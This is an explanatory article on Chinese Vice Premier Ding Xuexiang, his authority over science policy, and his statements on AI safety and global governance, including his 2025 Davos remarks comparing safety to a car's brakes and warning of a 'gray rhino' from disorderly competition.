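# Ding Xuexiang on AI safety and global AI governance

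## Who Ding Xuexiang is and what authority he has over AI policy

Ding Xuexiang (丁薛祥) is the first-ranked of China's four vice premiers, the deputies to the head of government. He sits on the Politburo Standing Committee, the seven-member body at the top of the Chinese Communist Party, and heads the Central Science and Technology Commission, the Party body that directs science and technology policy. People outside China who follow artificial intelligence know him mostly for a short answer he gave at Davos in January 2025, in which he compared safety to a car's brakes. The significance of that answer depends on what he controls and how freely someone in his position can speak.

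### Career

Ding earned an engineering degree in 1982 and joined the Shanghai Research Institute of Materials. He stayed for 17 years, first as a researcher, later as an administrator and from 1996 as director. In 1999 he moved into city government as deputy head of Shanghai's science and technology commission. He then ran one of the city's districts and worked in the Party's personnel and office departments. In 2007 Xi Jinping was Shanghai's Party secretary for some months, and Ding became secretary-general of the city's Party committee, the official who manages its day-to-day work.

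Xi took over the national Party in late 2012, and the next year Ding followed him to Beijing to run his personal office. From 2017 Ding also headed the Party's General Office, which manages the top leadership's documents and meetings, and sat on the wider Politburo. He joined the Standing Committee in October 2022, where he ranks sixth, and became vice premier in March 2023. He had never run a province or a ministry. His standing rests on long service close to Xi and on his technical background, which is in materials rather than computing. Jimmy Goodrich, a fellow at a University of California research institute, notes in *Reading the Tea Leaves on China's New Central Science and Technology Commission* (2024) that Ding is the only trained engineer on the Standing Committee.

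Ding is still a Standing Committee member and vice premier. Xinhua, the state news agency, gave him both titles on 2 December 2026 in *Chinese vice premier to attend 2026 Zhengzhou-Luxembourg "Air Silk Road" Forum* (2026).

### The Central Science and Technology Commission

The Party created the commission in March 2023 as part of a wider reorganisation of Party and state bodies. The founding text, *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions* (2023, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology), gives the commission's purpose as strengthening the Party centre's "centralized and unified leadership" over science and technology. The commission deliberates on national strategies and plans, chooses the major state research projects, decides how to arrange the national laboratories and coordinates military with civilian research. It replaced four older leading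 groups. The Ministry of Science and Technology became its office, and a national committee on the ethics of science now works under it.

Xinhua's *China to restructure ministry in sci-tech self-reliance drive* (2023) tied the ministry's overhaul to difficulties in "key and core technologies" and to the goal of self-reliance. Foreign analysts saw the overhaul as preparation for longer technological competition with the United States. The commission outranks any ministry. *Governance Restructuring of China's Science and Technology System* (Qian, 2023) describes it as the highest authority in the field, directly under the Politburo.

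For more than a year, outsiders did not know who led the commission. Asia Society's *Beijing's Tech Restructuring Signals Enhanced Competition With the United States* presumed in 2023 that Xi would. On 25 June 2024, Xinhua's *Senior Chinese official urges promotion of sci-tech advancement* (2024), published on the government's website, described Ding as the commission's director. Zheng, in *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology*, took the news as a sign that Xi was delegating more in his third term. Xinhua used the title again on 13 January 2025, eight days before Ding spoke at Davos, in *Senior Chinese official urges promotion of sci-tech advancements* (2025), and in January 2026, in *Senior Chinese official urges steady, sustained sci-tech progress* (2026). Official sources therefore confirm that Ding leads the commission, though some writers still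 treat this as hearsay.

The commission's day-to-day work is harder to establish, but Goodrich pieced together an account of it from local newspapers and ministry notices. The commission seems to meet about once a quarter. It approved a national project on deep-earth exploration and mining, and in November 2023 it issued a plan naming the regions that are to become innovation centres. Its office approved a new laboratory in Xinjiang for extracting very deep oil, and it receives reports twice a year on how ministries are carrying out their research projects.

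The commission's influence comes mainly from its control over research funding. MacroPolo's *The Technocracy* (2024) reports that the commission, acting through the science ministry, had already made the industry ministry, the environment ministry and the Chinese Academy of Engineering adopt guidelines stressing the commission's oversight of centrally funded research. Anyone who wants those funds has to fit the commission's priorities, which MacroPolo expects Ding largely to set himself. MacroPolo also doubts that all the agencies, firms and laboratories involved will comply, a problem that earlier bodies of this kind never solved.

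Public evidence linking the commission to AI is sparse. As of September 2024, Goodrich could find almost no public reference connecting it to AI or semiconductors, although he thought it was almost certainly working on both behind closed doors. Daily Sabah has since reported that state media have identified Ding as the man running the national semiconductor strategy, in an article about a secret project in Shenzhen to build the machines that print the most advanced chips. No comparable report links the commission to rules for AI models.

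### Who handles AI

No single Chinese body is in charge of AI policy. The fullest public account of how responsibility is divided is *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* by Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy. He wrote it after the May 2026 summit between Xi and Donald Trump, when the two governments had just agreed to open a dialogue on AI. He warns that parts of it are informed speculation, since disputes over authority inside the system are hard to see from outside. The table is based on his account.

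| Body | Its part in AI policy | Leader or Party body above it |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Long-range science strategy, funding of major projects | Ding, through the commission |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency | Coordination between ministries, the "AI+" plan to spread AI through the economy, computing power | Ding, by government portfolio; also Vice Premier He Lifeng and Premier Li Qiang |
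| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial uses, industry standards, technical support for regulation | Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Binding rules on AI services, registration and testing of models | Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | International negotiations on AI | Central Foreign Affairs Commission |

The Cyberspace Administration matters most for AI regulation. It wrote the rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI-made content, and developers must register their models with it and have them tested before release. For most of the past five years it focused mainly on politically unwelcome output. More recently its subordinate bodies have taken up cyberattacks, AI agents and loss of control (the risk that AI systems act beyond human direction or correction).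 Ding does not oversee this work, and Cai Qi chairs the Party commission above the agency.

Zhang Guoqing, who went to the Paris AI summit in February 2025 as Xi's special representative, deals with AI mainly through industry. Geopolitechs' *China's Vice Premier ZHANG Guoqing will attend Paris AI Action Summit* (2025) lists his responsibilities as industry, information technology and work safety, and describes his inspection tours from October 2023 to October 2024, which included a robot maker, a car company and AI firms. The ministry he oversees is listed first among the issuers of a policy on AI in manufacturing, which CSET translated as *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*. The other issuers include the Cyberspace Administration, the NDRC and the education ministry. Chinese agencies often issue AI policies jointly, and the order in which they are listed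 is a fair guide to who did the work.

Ding's strongest formal link to AI may be through the NDRC rather than the science ministry. According to Sheehan, the leadership gave the NDRC the job of coordinating AI policy between ministries after ChatGPT appeared, but never announced this. The agency falls within Ding's government portfolio, which would explain why he spent part of May 2026 inspecting data centres in Beijing, Hebei and Inner Mongolia for a national computing network, as Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout* (2026) reports. But Sheehan considers He Lifeng's link to the agency more important than Ding's. He Lifeng ran the NDRC before he became vice premier, and one of his protégés runs it now.

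### What he can decide

Within the commission, Ding can raise or lower the priority of a research field, and funding and laboratories will tend to follow. He can also press the ministries in his portfolio to move faster. These powers give him considerable influence over how quickly China builds AI and what hardware it uses.

His power over how China restrains AI is much weaker. The ethics committee under his commission gives him a formal role, but Sheehan notes that the industry ministry took the lead when the government finally made ethics reviews for sensitive research part of regulation in 2025. Sheehan also observes that the bodies above the ministries give political direction and approval but seldom work on the details of rules. Ding could help block or speed up an AI regulation but could not issue one alone. As one of the seven members of the Standing Committee, he also has a say in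 the largest questions.

In government, Ding answers to the premier. The draft revision of the law on the State Council, China's cabinet, puts the premier in charge and has the vice premiers assist him, each in an assigned area (NPC Observer, *中华人民共和国国务院组织法(修订草案)*, 2023). Premier Li Qiang has used that seniority on AI by presiding over a cabinet study session on the subject in February 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for comprehensive push in AI innovation, application* (2026). The same draft has vice premiers represent the cabinet abroad "according to unified arrangements" (根据统一安排). A vice premier attends a foreign conference on assignment and has no authority to bind China to anything the leadership has not already agreed to.

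### How Chinese leaders speak in public

Staff write a Chinese leader's formal speeches in advance, and the departments concerned usually see the draft. The largest texts have their own drafting committees. Ding did drafting work himself as an aide, and had a reputation for turning his superiors' spoken remarks into official notices quickly and without notes.

State media decide how much of a leader's remarks the public sees. The Party's newspaper, People's Daily (2026), printed Xi's July 2026 speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai as a first-person text, including the greetings. State media usually summarize Ding's domestic remarks. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses high-quality development in east China's Jiangxi* (2026) covers a three-day tour without quoting a single sentence from him. It reports what he "called for" and "stressed" in phrases that could have come from any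 of his colleagues.

A Standing Committee member who speaks in public is stating an agreed position. Party rules allow members to argue before a decision, but afterwards the minority must follow the majority and everyone must follow the centre. Ding's speech to the Eastern Economic Forum in Vladivostok repeated points Xi had made about AI seven weeks earlier, in July. Sputnik's *丁薛祥：确保人工智能始终能够处于人类的掌控之中至关重要* (2026) carries the Chinese text. Like Xi, Ding called AI a new engine of world growth and an accelerator of the shift from old economic drivers to new ones. He also repeated Xi's points about a firm safety "bottom line", preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control. His phrasing was looser and more conversational, and he used a slightly different word for "control" (掌控, where Xi had 控制), but these differences are not a sound basis for any conclusion.

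Yet analysts do draw conclusions from small differences in wording, with some reason. When officials repeat the same approved phrases for years, a new phrase in a prepared text probably means that somebody proposed it and others let it through. In March 2026 the annual Government Work Report referred for the first time to creating "new forms of smart economy". According to an article carried by the World Internet Conference (2026), industry insiders and foreign investors took this as a sign that AI was moving from the laboratory into the foundations of the economy. The Beijing organisation Concordia AI paid similar attention to the wording of Ding's Davos answer. Its *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) highlighted "gray rhino", a term for a probable and visible danger that people neglect, because no Chinese leader had applied it to international AI competition before.

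The method works best on written documents and worst on live answers, where a speaker may use the first image that comes to mind. It also cannot show who wanted the change. Other officials talk about AI risk too. In September 2026, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control it, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

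### Anquan, and "development and security"

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security", so the English wording depends on the translator's choice. The Xinhua commentary *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系述评之二* (魏, 周 and colleagues, 2026) uses *anquan* when calling for AI to be safe and controllable, and again a few paragraphs later when quoting Xi's objection to countries that stretch the idea of national security. Sheehan uses both English words, translating the name of a new standards group as the "AI Safety/Security Working Group".

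The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so it covers many kinds of AI risk. Concordia AI reports that a Politburo study session in February 2025 placed AI risks under public security, alongside disaster prevention, food and drug safety, and cybersecurity. *Anquan* is also the word in the Cyberspace Administration's "content security", which means keeping forbidden political material out of a model's answers. It can even cover developing AI more slowly than other countries, which English speakers would hardly call a safety issue but which an essay from a think tank close to the security services, summarised by Concordia AI, counts among the risks to national security. When Ding says that AI needs *anquan*, he may be thinking of runaway systems, hackers, dissidents or American chip controls, and only the surrounding sentences can help narrow down which he means.

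The word usually appears in the phrase "development and security" (发展和安全), the official formula that growth and the control of risk must be balanced and support each other. The Party applies it to finance, energy and food as well as AI. Xi compares AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. 魏 and colleagues explain that speed and steadiness sustain each other, and that making AI trustworthy does not mean putting it in shackles.

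An official who follows the formula never has to say which half takes priority when the two conflict, and the balance can shift considerably without any change in the wording. Between 2020 and 2022, Beijing cracked down on its technology companies. Then ChatGPT exposed what Sheehan calls an "alarming gap" with the United States, and the leadership reconsidered the balance between control and growth.

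## What Ding has said about AI, at Davos and since

Ding spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump began his second term. Neither Trump nor Xi attended. Bela, Chen and colleagues described Ding in *Ding warns Davos AI can be 'Ali Baba's cave' or Pandora's box* as the first senior Chinese leader since the inauguration to address foreign worries about China's economy and diplomacy. He discussed AI in his prepared address and then in answering questions from Klaus Schwab, the forum's founder, but mentioned its dangers only in his answers.

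### The prepared address

The meeting's theme was "Collaboration for the Intelligent Age". In his address, published as *Davos 2025* (Ding, 2025), Ding made four proposals to the world and then described three trends in the Chinese economy. He discussed AI under the third proposal, on new sources of growth, where he said that AI, quantum technology and biomedicine were flourishing and that countries should seize the opportunity.

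The only problem Ding connected with AI was its unequal spread. He said the gaps between rich and poor countries in technology, digital access and AI were still widening. He wanted developing countries to get more help building AI infrastructure so that they could board "the fast train of digital economic development".

Ding named no risk from AI itself anywhere in the address. His fourth proposal, on global challenges, would have been the natural place for a warning about AI, but he listed climate change, food security and energy security. When he repeated the official line that security and development reinforce each other, he was introducing a passage about wars and regional conflicts.

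Officials in several departments would normally have seen that text beforehand, so the omission was probably deliberate or at least acceptable to them. Ding spoke about risk only because Schwab asked. Hosts of such sessions often agree on questions with the speaker in advance, and Ding had a precise figure ready, so he may well have prepared his answer, though no public account confirms or rules this out.

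### The reply to Schwab

The fullest official account of Ding's answer to Schwab is the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai's *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025), a third-person summary from the Foreign Ministry. In the ministry's wording, Schwab asked how AI and other innovations could better serve all humanity.

Ding began by calling the change revolutionary rather than gradual. He then said that China cooperates on science and technology with more than 160 countries and regions, and that it has stepped up its sharing with the Global South so that innovation does not become "a game reserved for rich countries and rich people".

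Ding then said that AI can drive development but can also become a source of danger, so China tries to balance development and security. He compared this to driving on an expressway, where a driver who doesn't trust the brakes will not feel safe pressing the accelerator. He said China is developing AI mainly to change its economy and improve the lives of its 1.4 billion people. It will not blindly copy other countries or engage in "excessive international competition", he said, and it has the laws and institutions to manage the technology.

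He turned to the international problem only after that. He said that governing AI is a challenge for the whole world and that disorderly competition between countries would produce a "gray rhino". In his view, the United Nations had managed nuclear safety and biosecurity effectively for decades, and its experience would be useful for AI. He therefore argued that countries should support the UN in a central role and write strong rules together, so that AI becomes "Ali Baba's treasure cave" rather than "Pandora's box".

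A state media report, Xinhua's *Chinese vice-premier urges tech innovations for global benefit* (2025), included the rhino, the cave and the box from Ding's reply but omitted the car and the promise to avoid excessive competition. Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang reiterates China's AI positions at Davos* (2025) interpreted the reply as implying that China's approach to AI differs from America's.

### The brake

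In Ding's comparison with a car, the driver wants to go fast and the brake makes that possible. This is the "development and security" formula in everyday language. The comparison sounds cautious, but Ding's reply did not ask any country to slow down. He went on to express confidence in China's own regulation, and if China's brake already works, as he implied, China has good reason to accelerate.

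Ding also did not explain what would count as a brake on AI. He could have meant rules requiring developers to register and test their models, or a technical means of stopping a system that misbehaves. In January 2025 China had many such rules, aimed mostly at political content, but no country had a reliable method for ensuring that people could correct or shut down a very capable system. Ding therefore had more reason to be confident about censorship than about keeping such a system under control.

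The comparison is also limited because it involves only one car. Competition is dangerous because drivers who would all prefer good brakes may skimp on them when they see someone else pulling ahead, and one careful driver cannot solve that problem. Ding seems to have recognised this, since he turned to international rules straight afterwards, but by then he had stopped using the car comparison.

### What the "gray rhino" is

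The American writer Michele Wucker coined the term "gray rhino", and Chinese officials began using it in 2017, mostly for financial dangers such as debt. Cao (2025), in the China Daily article *Chinese vice premier calls for responsible AI global governance*, defined it as "a visible but ignored risk with serious consequences". This definition does not identify the danger Ding had in mind, and the English versions of his sentence differ.

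The newsletter Geopolitechs published what it called a transcript, but most of the text is in the third person. A CNBC report published by NBC New York, *Trade war has no winners, China's vice premier warns*, quotes the live interpreter. So does *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that warns of human extinction from advanced AI. MIRI took the quotation from C-SPAN's video of the session.

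| Version | The competition | The result |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign Ministry summary | "disorderly competition", if nobody stops countries from "descending" into it | "it would turn into a 'gray rhino'", directly ahead |
| Xinhua | "disorderly competition among nations" | "could lead to a 'gray rhino' scenario" |
| Geopolitechs | "uncontrolled competition among nations" | "the 'gray rhino' risks will become imminent" |
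| Cao | competition that continues "without order or regulation" | "could lead to a 'grey rhino' scenario" |
| Live interpreter, in MIRI | "this reckless competition among countries", if allowed to continue | "we will see a 'gray rhino'" |

"Reckless" accuses competitors of knowing the danger and ignoring it, while "disorderly" means only that there are no rules. "Disorderly" fits the rest of the answer better, because Ding went on to propose rules. If he said 无序, the word that "disorderly" usually translates, he was using a term the Party had already used at home. During its crackdown on technology companies, it had opposed the "disorderly expansion of capital", meaning growth outside state direction.

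The versions also differ on whether the reckless competition has already begun. In the interpreter's version, countries are already competing recklessly and must not "continue". Cao also describes the competition as continuing. In the Foreign Ministry's summary, countries have yet to "descend" into it. An American reader could take the interpreter's sentence as a complaint about what the United States was doing that week, and the ministry's as a general remark about the future. None of these versions is a word-for-word translation of Ding's Chinese, so little can be concluded from either the adjective or the tense. MIRI's quotation accurately records what the English-speaking audience heard.

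The versions also differ on whether the competition is the rhino or brings one closer. In the ministry's sentence, "it" could refer to the competition or to the whole problem of governing AI. The other versions treat the rhino as a consequence of the competition, which implies some further harm that Ding did not identify. He did not mention loss of control, AI-designed weapons, cyberattacks or mass unemployment. He was equally unspecific about Pandora's box. Cao's article refers to a "'Pandora's box' of uncontrollable risks", which sounds close to loss of control, but the last three words are the reporter's.

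Ding was more specific in his other answer, which responded to a question about global governance and China's role in preventing a divided world, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Ding Xuexiang on Improving Global Governance and Safeguarding the International Order* (2025). Cao and Xing (2025), in *Global unity stressed at Davos*, quote him as saying that a divided world could "relapse into confrontation and even wars". He may have had the same fear when he spoke of AI, that hostile blocs would also fight over the technology. The text gives less support for reading his remarks as a warning about machines escaping control.

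### The United Nations as a model

In the interpreter's version, Ding mentioned the rhino and then asked "what to do about it?" His answer was the UN, though the wording again varies. In the ministry's version, he says it is important to support the UN. In the interpreter's, he says "We stand ready" to take part in discussions on robust rules, which is closer to an offer from China. He does not propose a treaty, limit or inspector in either version.

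His two precedents are very different. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which belongs to the wider UN system, sends inspectors to check that countries without nuclear weapons are not secretly diverting uranium or plutonium to make them. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union ran a vast secret germ-weapons programme after joining it. Negotiators spent years on a system of inspections, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. The ministry's summary is generous in calling the UN's record in both fields "effective".

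The nuclear case is the stronger one, but it may not be the one Ding meant. The ministry wrote "nuclear safety", while Geopolitechs wrote "nuclear and biological security", and the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security. Nuclear safety in the narrow sense means preventing accidents at reactors. The atomic energy agency publishes standards for this and organises reviews by foreign experts, but each country regulates its own plants. If that is the model Ding had in mind, an international AI regime would leave China's regulators in charge of Chinese AI, much as they are now.

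Inspection would be more demanding, and the methods used for nuclear material would be hard to apply to AI. Nuclear inspectors can count fissile material because it is scarce and difficult to produce, whereas a trained AI model is a file that a thief or an employee can copy in minutes. The large data centres where companies train models are easier to find, so inspectors would be more likely to target those.

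The nuclear system also requires inspections in countries that have given up nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept only voluntary ones. An AI agreement, by contrast, would most need to restrain the leading AI countries, including China. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their arsenals mainly through treaties with each other, beginning in 1972, and the UN played little part. If Ding's rhino is a race between Washington and Beijing, that history suggests direct talks would help more than a conference of all countries.

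The Chinese scholars Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025) also question such comparisons, identifying two mistakes in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (roughly, "Getting beyond the trap of the nuclear analogy"). One is to stress that both technologies are disruptive while overlooking how differently they work and spread. The other is to see the United States and China as a new pair of Cold War superpowers and forget everyone else. The second objection also counts against a purely bilateral deal, and gives some support to Ding's preference for the UN.

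Under the nuclear bargain, countries renounced the bomb in exchange for a promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology. Ding wants poorer countries to share in AI, so he might accept a similar exchange of restraint for access. But the nuclear bargain also permanently divided countries that may have the weapons from those that may not, and he had just objected to innovation being a game for the rich.

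### Statements before and after Davos

Ding's warning at Davos about competition does not appear in the published accounts of his later remarks on AI. Most of those accounts are summaries, and their editors could have cut it, but it is also missing from the one complete speech among them.

He did not use the rhino image in the speech he gave two months before Davos, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, either. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier calls for global joint efforts to build digital future* (2024) reports that on 20 November he listed AI with big data, cloud computing and blockchain as technologies that were helping the economy. The problems he raised were the widening digital divide and worsening cybersecurity. He proposed joint research and more cooperation on AI, and he wanted countries to govern cyberspace together. He raised the concern for poorer countries again at Davos.

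The complete speech dates from 27 March 2025, nine weeks after Davos, when he opened the Boao Forum for Asia on the island of Hainan. In *Working Together to Meet Global Challenges And Build a Shared Asian Home*, Ding (2025) presented AI purely as good news. He said Asia was moving to the forefront of the field. He cited the latest Chinese humanoid robots and large AI models as successes that had raised confidence in the market, and predicted that AI would thrive across China, along with quantum technology and drones and other low-flying aircraft. He did not mention the dangers of AI, even in the section on peace and stability. Boao is meant to attract investors, which probably explains much of the tone. The omission also suggests that the Davos warning had not become a standard part of his speeches.

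Ding devoted his keynote at the Digital China Summit in Fuzhou on 29 April 2026 to AI. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses AI self-reliance, open cooperation* (2026) reports that he made five points. He first called for self-reliance, saying Chinese AI must forge its own path so that it can withstand outside pressure and "attempts at suppression". His second and third points were wider use of AI in industry and closer coordination among the companies that build it. Fourth, he called for international cooperation on computing power, data and talent. His fifth point was safety, and he called for stronger regulation so that AI always serves humanity and stays under human control.

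That final point was more specific than anything he had said at Davos about the risks of the technology itself. The first point fits poorly with his earlier promise, though it does not contradict it, because he had ruled out only "excessive" competition. A country that builds its own chips and models because it expects foreign suppression is competing hard, and American officials can give the same defensive reason for what they do. Ding has not said how either side would know when competition had become excessive.

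In Vladivostok on 3 September 2026, he put safety second of four points, after development. Sputnik's Chinese text adds two statements to his remarks on misuse and human control: that AI is the common product of human intelligence and must not become a "new historical injustice" (新的历史不公正), and that he wanted the UN to have a key role in governing it. This was the closest he came to repeating his Davos answer. He again worried about poorer countries and looked to the UN for a remedy, but he left out the race between countries.

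The setting may partly explain that. Ding was a guest of Russia, and a warning about disorderly competition would have had no obvious target in the room. Xinhua's report on his appearance, *Chinese vice premier calls for closer China-Russia regional cooperation* (Lin, 2026), opened with plans to link development in north-east China and the Russian Far East. Vladimir Putin welcomed China's initiative to unite countries in developing AI and guarding against its risks, according to *普京：AI会带来很大好处，同时也存在一定风险，俄方欢迎中方有关倡议* (Zhang, 2026).

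Ding's call for human control is also weaker than a warning about runaway AI. He set a goal but did not say how likely people are to fail at it or why. Xi went a little further in July 2026, when he urged countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", in the translation that MIRI quotes. The available accounts of Ding's remarks do not contain that phrase.

Ding's most recent reported statement on AI appears to be from 13 October 2026, when he met the advisory board of Tsinghua University's business school in Beijing. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026) says that the meeting focused on developing and governing AI. Ding told the board, which includes foreign chief executives, that he welcomed their support for WAICO, the international AI organisation that China launched in Shanghai, and their participation in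 it. He also spoke of shared prosperity and common security. Xinhua does not mention competition or the UN. The visitors, led by Tim Cook, best known for running Apple, praised China's progress in AI and promised to stay committed to the Chinese market. Xinhua does not report what they said about joining WAICO's work.

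## How Ding's words fit China's official position, and who spoke in Paris

Three weeks after Davos, Zhang Guoqing, another vice premier, attended the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 as Xi Jinping's special representative and gave China's speech. Some news reports had said Ding was expected to attend, and he is often mistakenly named as China's envoy there.

### The Paris summit

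On 4 February, Rojas (2025) reported for the news agency AFP, in *U.S. Vice President JD Vance to attend French AI summit*, that Ding would be among the most prominent guests, alongside Vance and the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi. Rojas cited a French diplomatic source for Vance's attendance but none for Ding's. Three days later, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced that Zhang would be in France from 9 to 12 February (*President Xi Jinping's Special Representative and Vice Premier of the State Council*, 2025). On 10 February, the day Zhang spoke, Africanews still reported that Ding was attending.

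According to Xinhua's brief summary of the speech, *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025), Zhang said China was willing to work with other countries to promote AI development, safeguard security and share the results. He urged them to develop AI for good, cooperate more on innovation, spread the benefits widely and improve global governance. He also invited software developers to a conference in Shanghai later that month. CGTN's *China calls for common development, security in field of AI* (2025) also mentions an invitation to the city's World AI Conference, which China has since made the main venue for its AI diplomacy.

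China signed the summit's closing statement, as did 57 other countries, the European Union and the African Union, according to *China pursues AI development benefiting all* (Cao, 2025). The United States and the United Kingdom refused. *AI an Inclusive Tool for Global Development* (Gong, 2025) lists making AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" among the statement's six priorities. Concordia AI found that the statement mostly promoted development, and that the summit produced no concrete safety protocols of the kind agreed at earlier summits in Bletchley and Seoul. Signing therefore required little of China, and the American refusal made China look cooperative by comparison.

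China raised its level of representation by choosing Zhang. A vice minister of science and technology led its delegation to the Bletchley summit in 2023 and, as Geopolitechs points out, did not have the title of special representative. Zhang, who oversees industry, sits on the 24-member Politburo but not on its Standing Committee, so he ranks below Ding.

China may have sent someone of Ding's rank as much because of its relations with France as because of AI. The Foreign Ministry's spokesman presented the trip as carrying out an agreement from Xi's visit to France in May 2024, when China said it was willing to take part in the summit. President Emmanuel Macron thanked Xi for sending a special representative. But Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, written by someone who attended several side events, describes the Chinese government delegation as "quite low-key".

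Zhang's reported remarks overlap with Ding's Davos reply on development and security, sharing the benefits, and the need for better governance. Neither Xinhua nor CGTN reports that Zhang warned about competition between countries or called for the United Nations to take the lead. Both reports are short, and Xinhua had also cut parts of Ding's answer, so Zhang may have said more. But if Beijing had wanted to make the "gray rhino" warning a standard line, an AI summit attended by the American vice president would have been an obvious place to repeat it.

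### The China AI Safety and Development Association

In Paris, the most explicit Chinese statements about extreme risk came from outside the government delegation. At a side event on 11 February, a group of Chinese institutions presented the China AI Safety and Development Association, which they described as China's equivalent of the AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States and elsewhere. Its members include Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, state-backed laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai, and two research bodies under the industry ministry.

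The association is much less substantial than the British institute, which tests advanced models and began with more than 100 staff and £50 million a year. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found no sign that the Chinese association had its own staff, budget or testing programme, and concluded that its main job was to represent China in talks with foreign institutes. Its Chinese name puts development before safety, the reverse of its English name.

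Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, wrote that the association had government support, but the exact relationship is unclear. Singer and colleagues suggest that the NDRC, the planning agency in Ding's portfolio, may have backed the association. Even if it did, that would not show that Ding was personally involved.

A launch document reprinted by Singer and colleagues proposes early-warning thresholds for AI systems that could cause catastrophe or threaten humanity's existence. The weaker Chinese version calls for early warnings about such systems but does not mention thresholds. Both versions describe a danger that Ding did not specify at Davos.

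The document also proposes that safety institutes work alongside the UN, which would remain the central forum. Duncan Cass-Beggs, of the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, doubted at the event that the UN could do so much. He argued that managing extreme risks such as loss of control depends more on coordination among the countries with the most advanced technology, according to the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University (2025), in *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event*. His argument applies equally to Ding's proposal at Davos.

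### What China had said before Davos

Most of Ding's reply restated existing policy. The main source is the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023), which Xi put forward in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit. The *Initiative* asks all countries to "put equal emphasis on development and security". It calls for AI that always remains under human control, a testing system based on risk levels, and joint action against misuse by terrorists and criminals. It also asks countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent about military AI.

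Much of the Initiative concerns access to AI. It says every country, whatever its size or social system, has an equal right to develop and use AI, and it promises developing countries more say in global AI governance. It opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. The United States had tightened its controls on chip exports to China that same week. Ding put this part of the Initiative in plainer words at Davos when he spoke of a game reserved for the rich.

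The Initiative supports discussions "within the United Nations framework" on creating an international body to govern AI, whereas Ding wanted a central role for the UN and strong rules but proposed no new body. China's Permanent Representative to the UN promptly asked the Secretary-General, on 23 October 2023, to circulate the Initiative as a General Assembly document.

Premier Li Qiang spoke at Davos in January 2024, a year before Ding, and the two appearances followed the same pattern. Li's prepared address (Li, 2024, *Davos 2024*) mentioned AI once, in a list with cloud computing, big data and blockchain. He discussed its dangers only afterwards, when Klaus Schwab asked him about AI governance. According to Caixin's *China Premier Says Humans Must Control Machines in AI Development* (2024), he said that humans must control the machines and not the reverse. Business Recorder quotes him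 as calling for "a red line that must not be crossed" and for AI that benefits "the overwhelming majority of mankind".

The reports do not record where Li would draw that line. The official summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) omits the line and keeps only his general wish for AI to be people-centred, inclusive and well governed. How vivid Li's warning seemed depended on which account people read, as was also true of Ding's reply a year later.

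Li also made a point similar to Ding's about competition. In the prepared address, he said that new technology had created "coopetition" between countries, and that only more cooperation on innovation could keep the competition healthy. He was talking about technology in general and presented competition as potentially useful. Ding applied the idea to AI and described what would happen if competition went wrong. According to Concordia AI, "disorderly competition" was as new to this subject as "gray rhino".

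The table compares Ding's reply with the earlier statements and with Xi's speech in Shanghai eighteen months later.

| Subject | Before Ding | Ding at Davos, January 2025 | Xi in Shanghai, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations | Talks within the UN framework on a new international body (Initiative) | A "central role" | An "important role" |
| Poorer countries | Equal rights and more say (Initiative); benefits for the majority (Li) | Innovation must not be a game for the rich | Training and technical help; no "new historical injustice" |
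| Development and security | "Equal emphasis" (Initiative) | A balance between them; the car and its brakes | Equal emphasis, in the Chinese text; a fast and steady horse |
| Human control | AI always under human control (Initiative); humans control machines (Li) | Not in the official summary | AI always under human control; measures against loss of control |
| Rivalry between countries | No exclusive groups (Initiative); healthy competition (Li) | "Disorderly competition" and the "gray rhino" | No overstretching of national security; competition not mentioned |

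Ding's rhino image seems to have had little influence on later official language, but Pandora's box did reappear. Singer and colleagues report that Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, used it in March 2025 when he argued for direct cooperation between the United States and China on governing AI. Ding had used it in support of the UN.

### From the Action Plan to WAICO

In July 2025 the World AI Conference in Shanghai released a successor to the Initiative, the Global AI Governance Action Plan. The text, Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), opens by describing AI as a driving force of a new technological revolution, much as Zhang had done in Paris. It also calls AI "an international public good that benefits mankind". That description supports China's case against export controls, because restricting access to a public good would mean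 withholding something that belongs to everyone.

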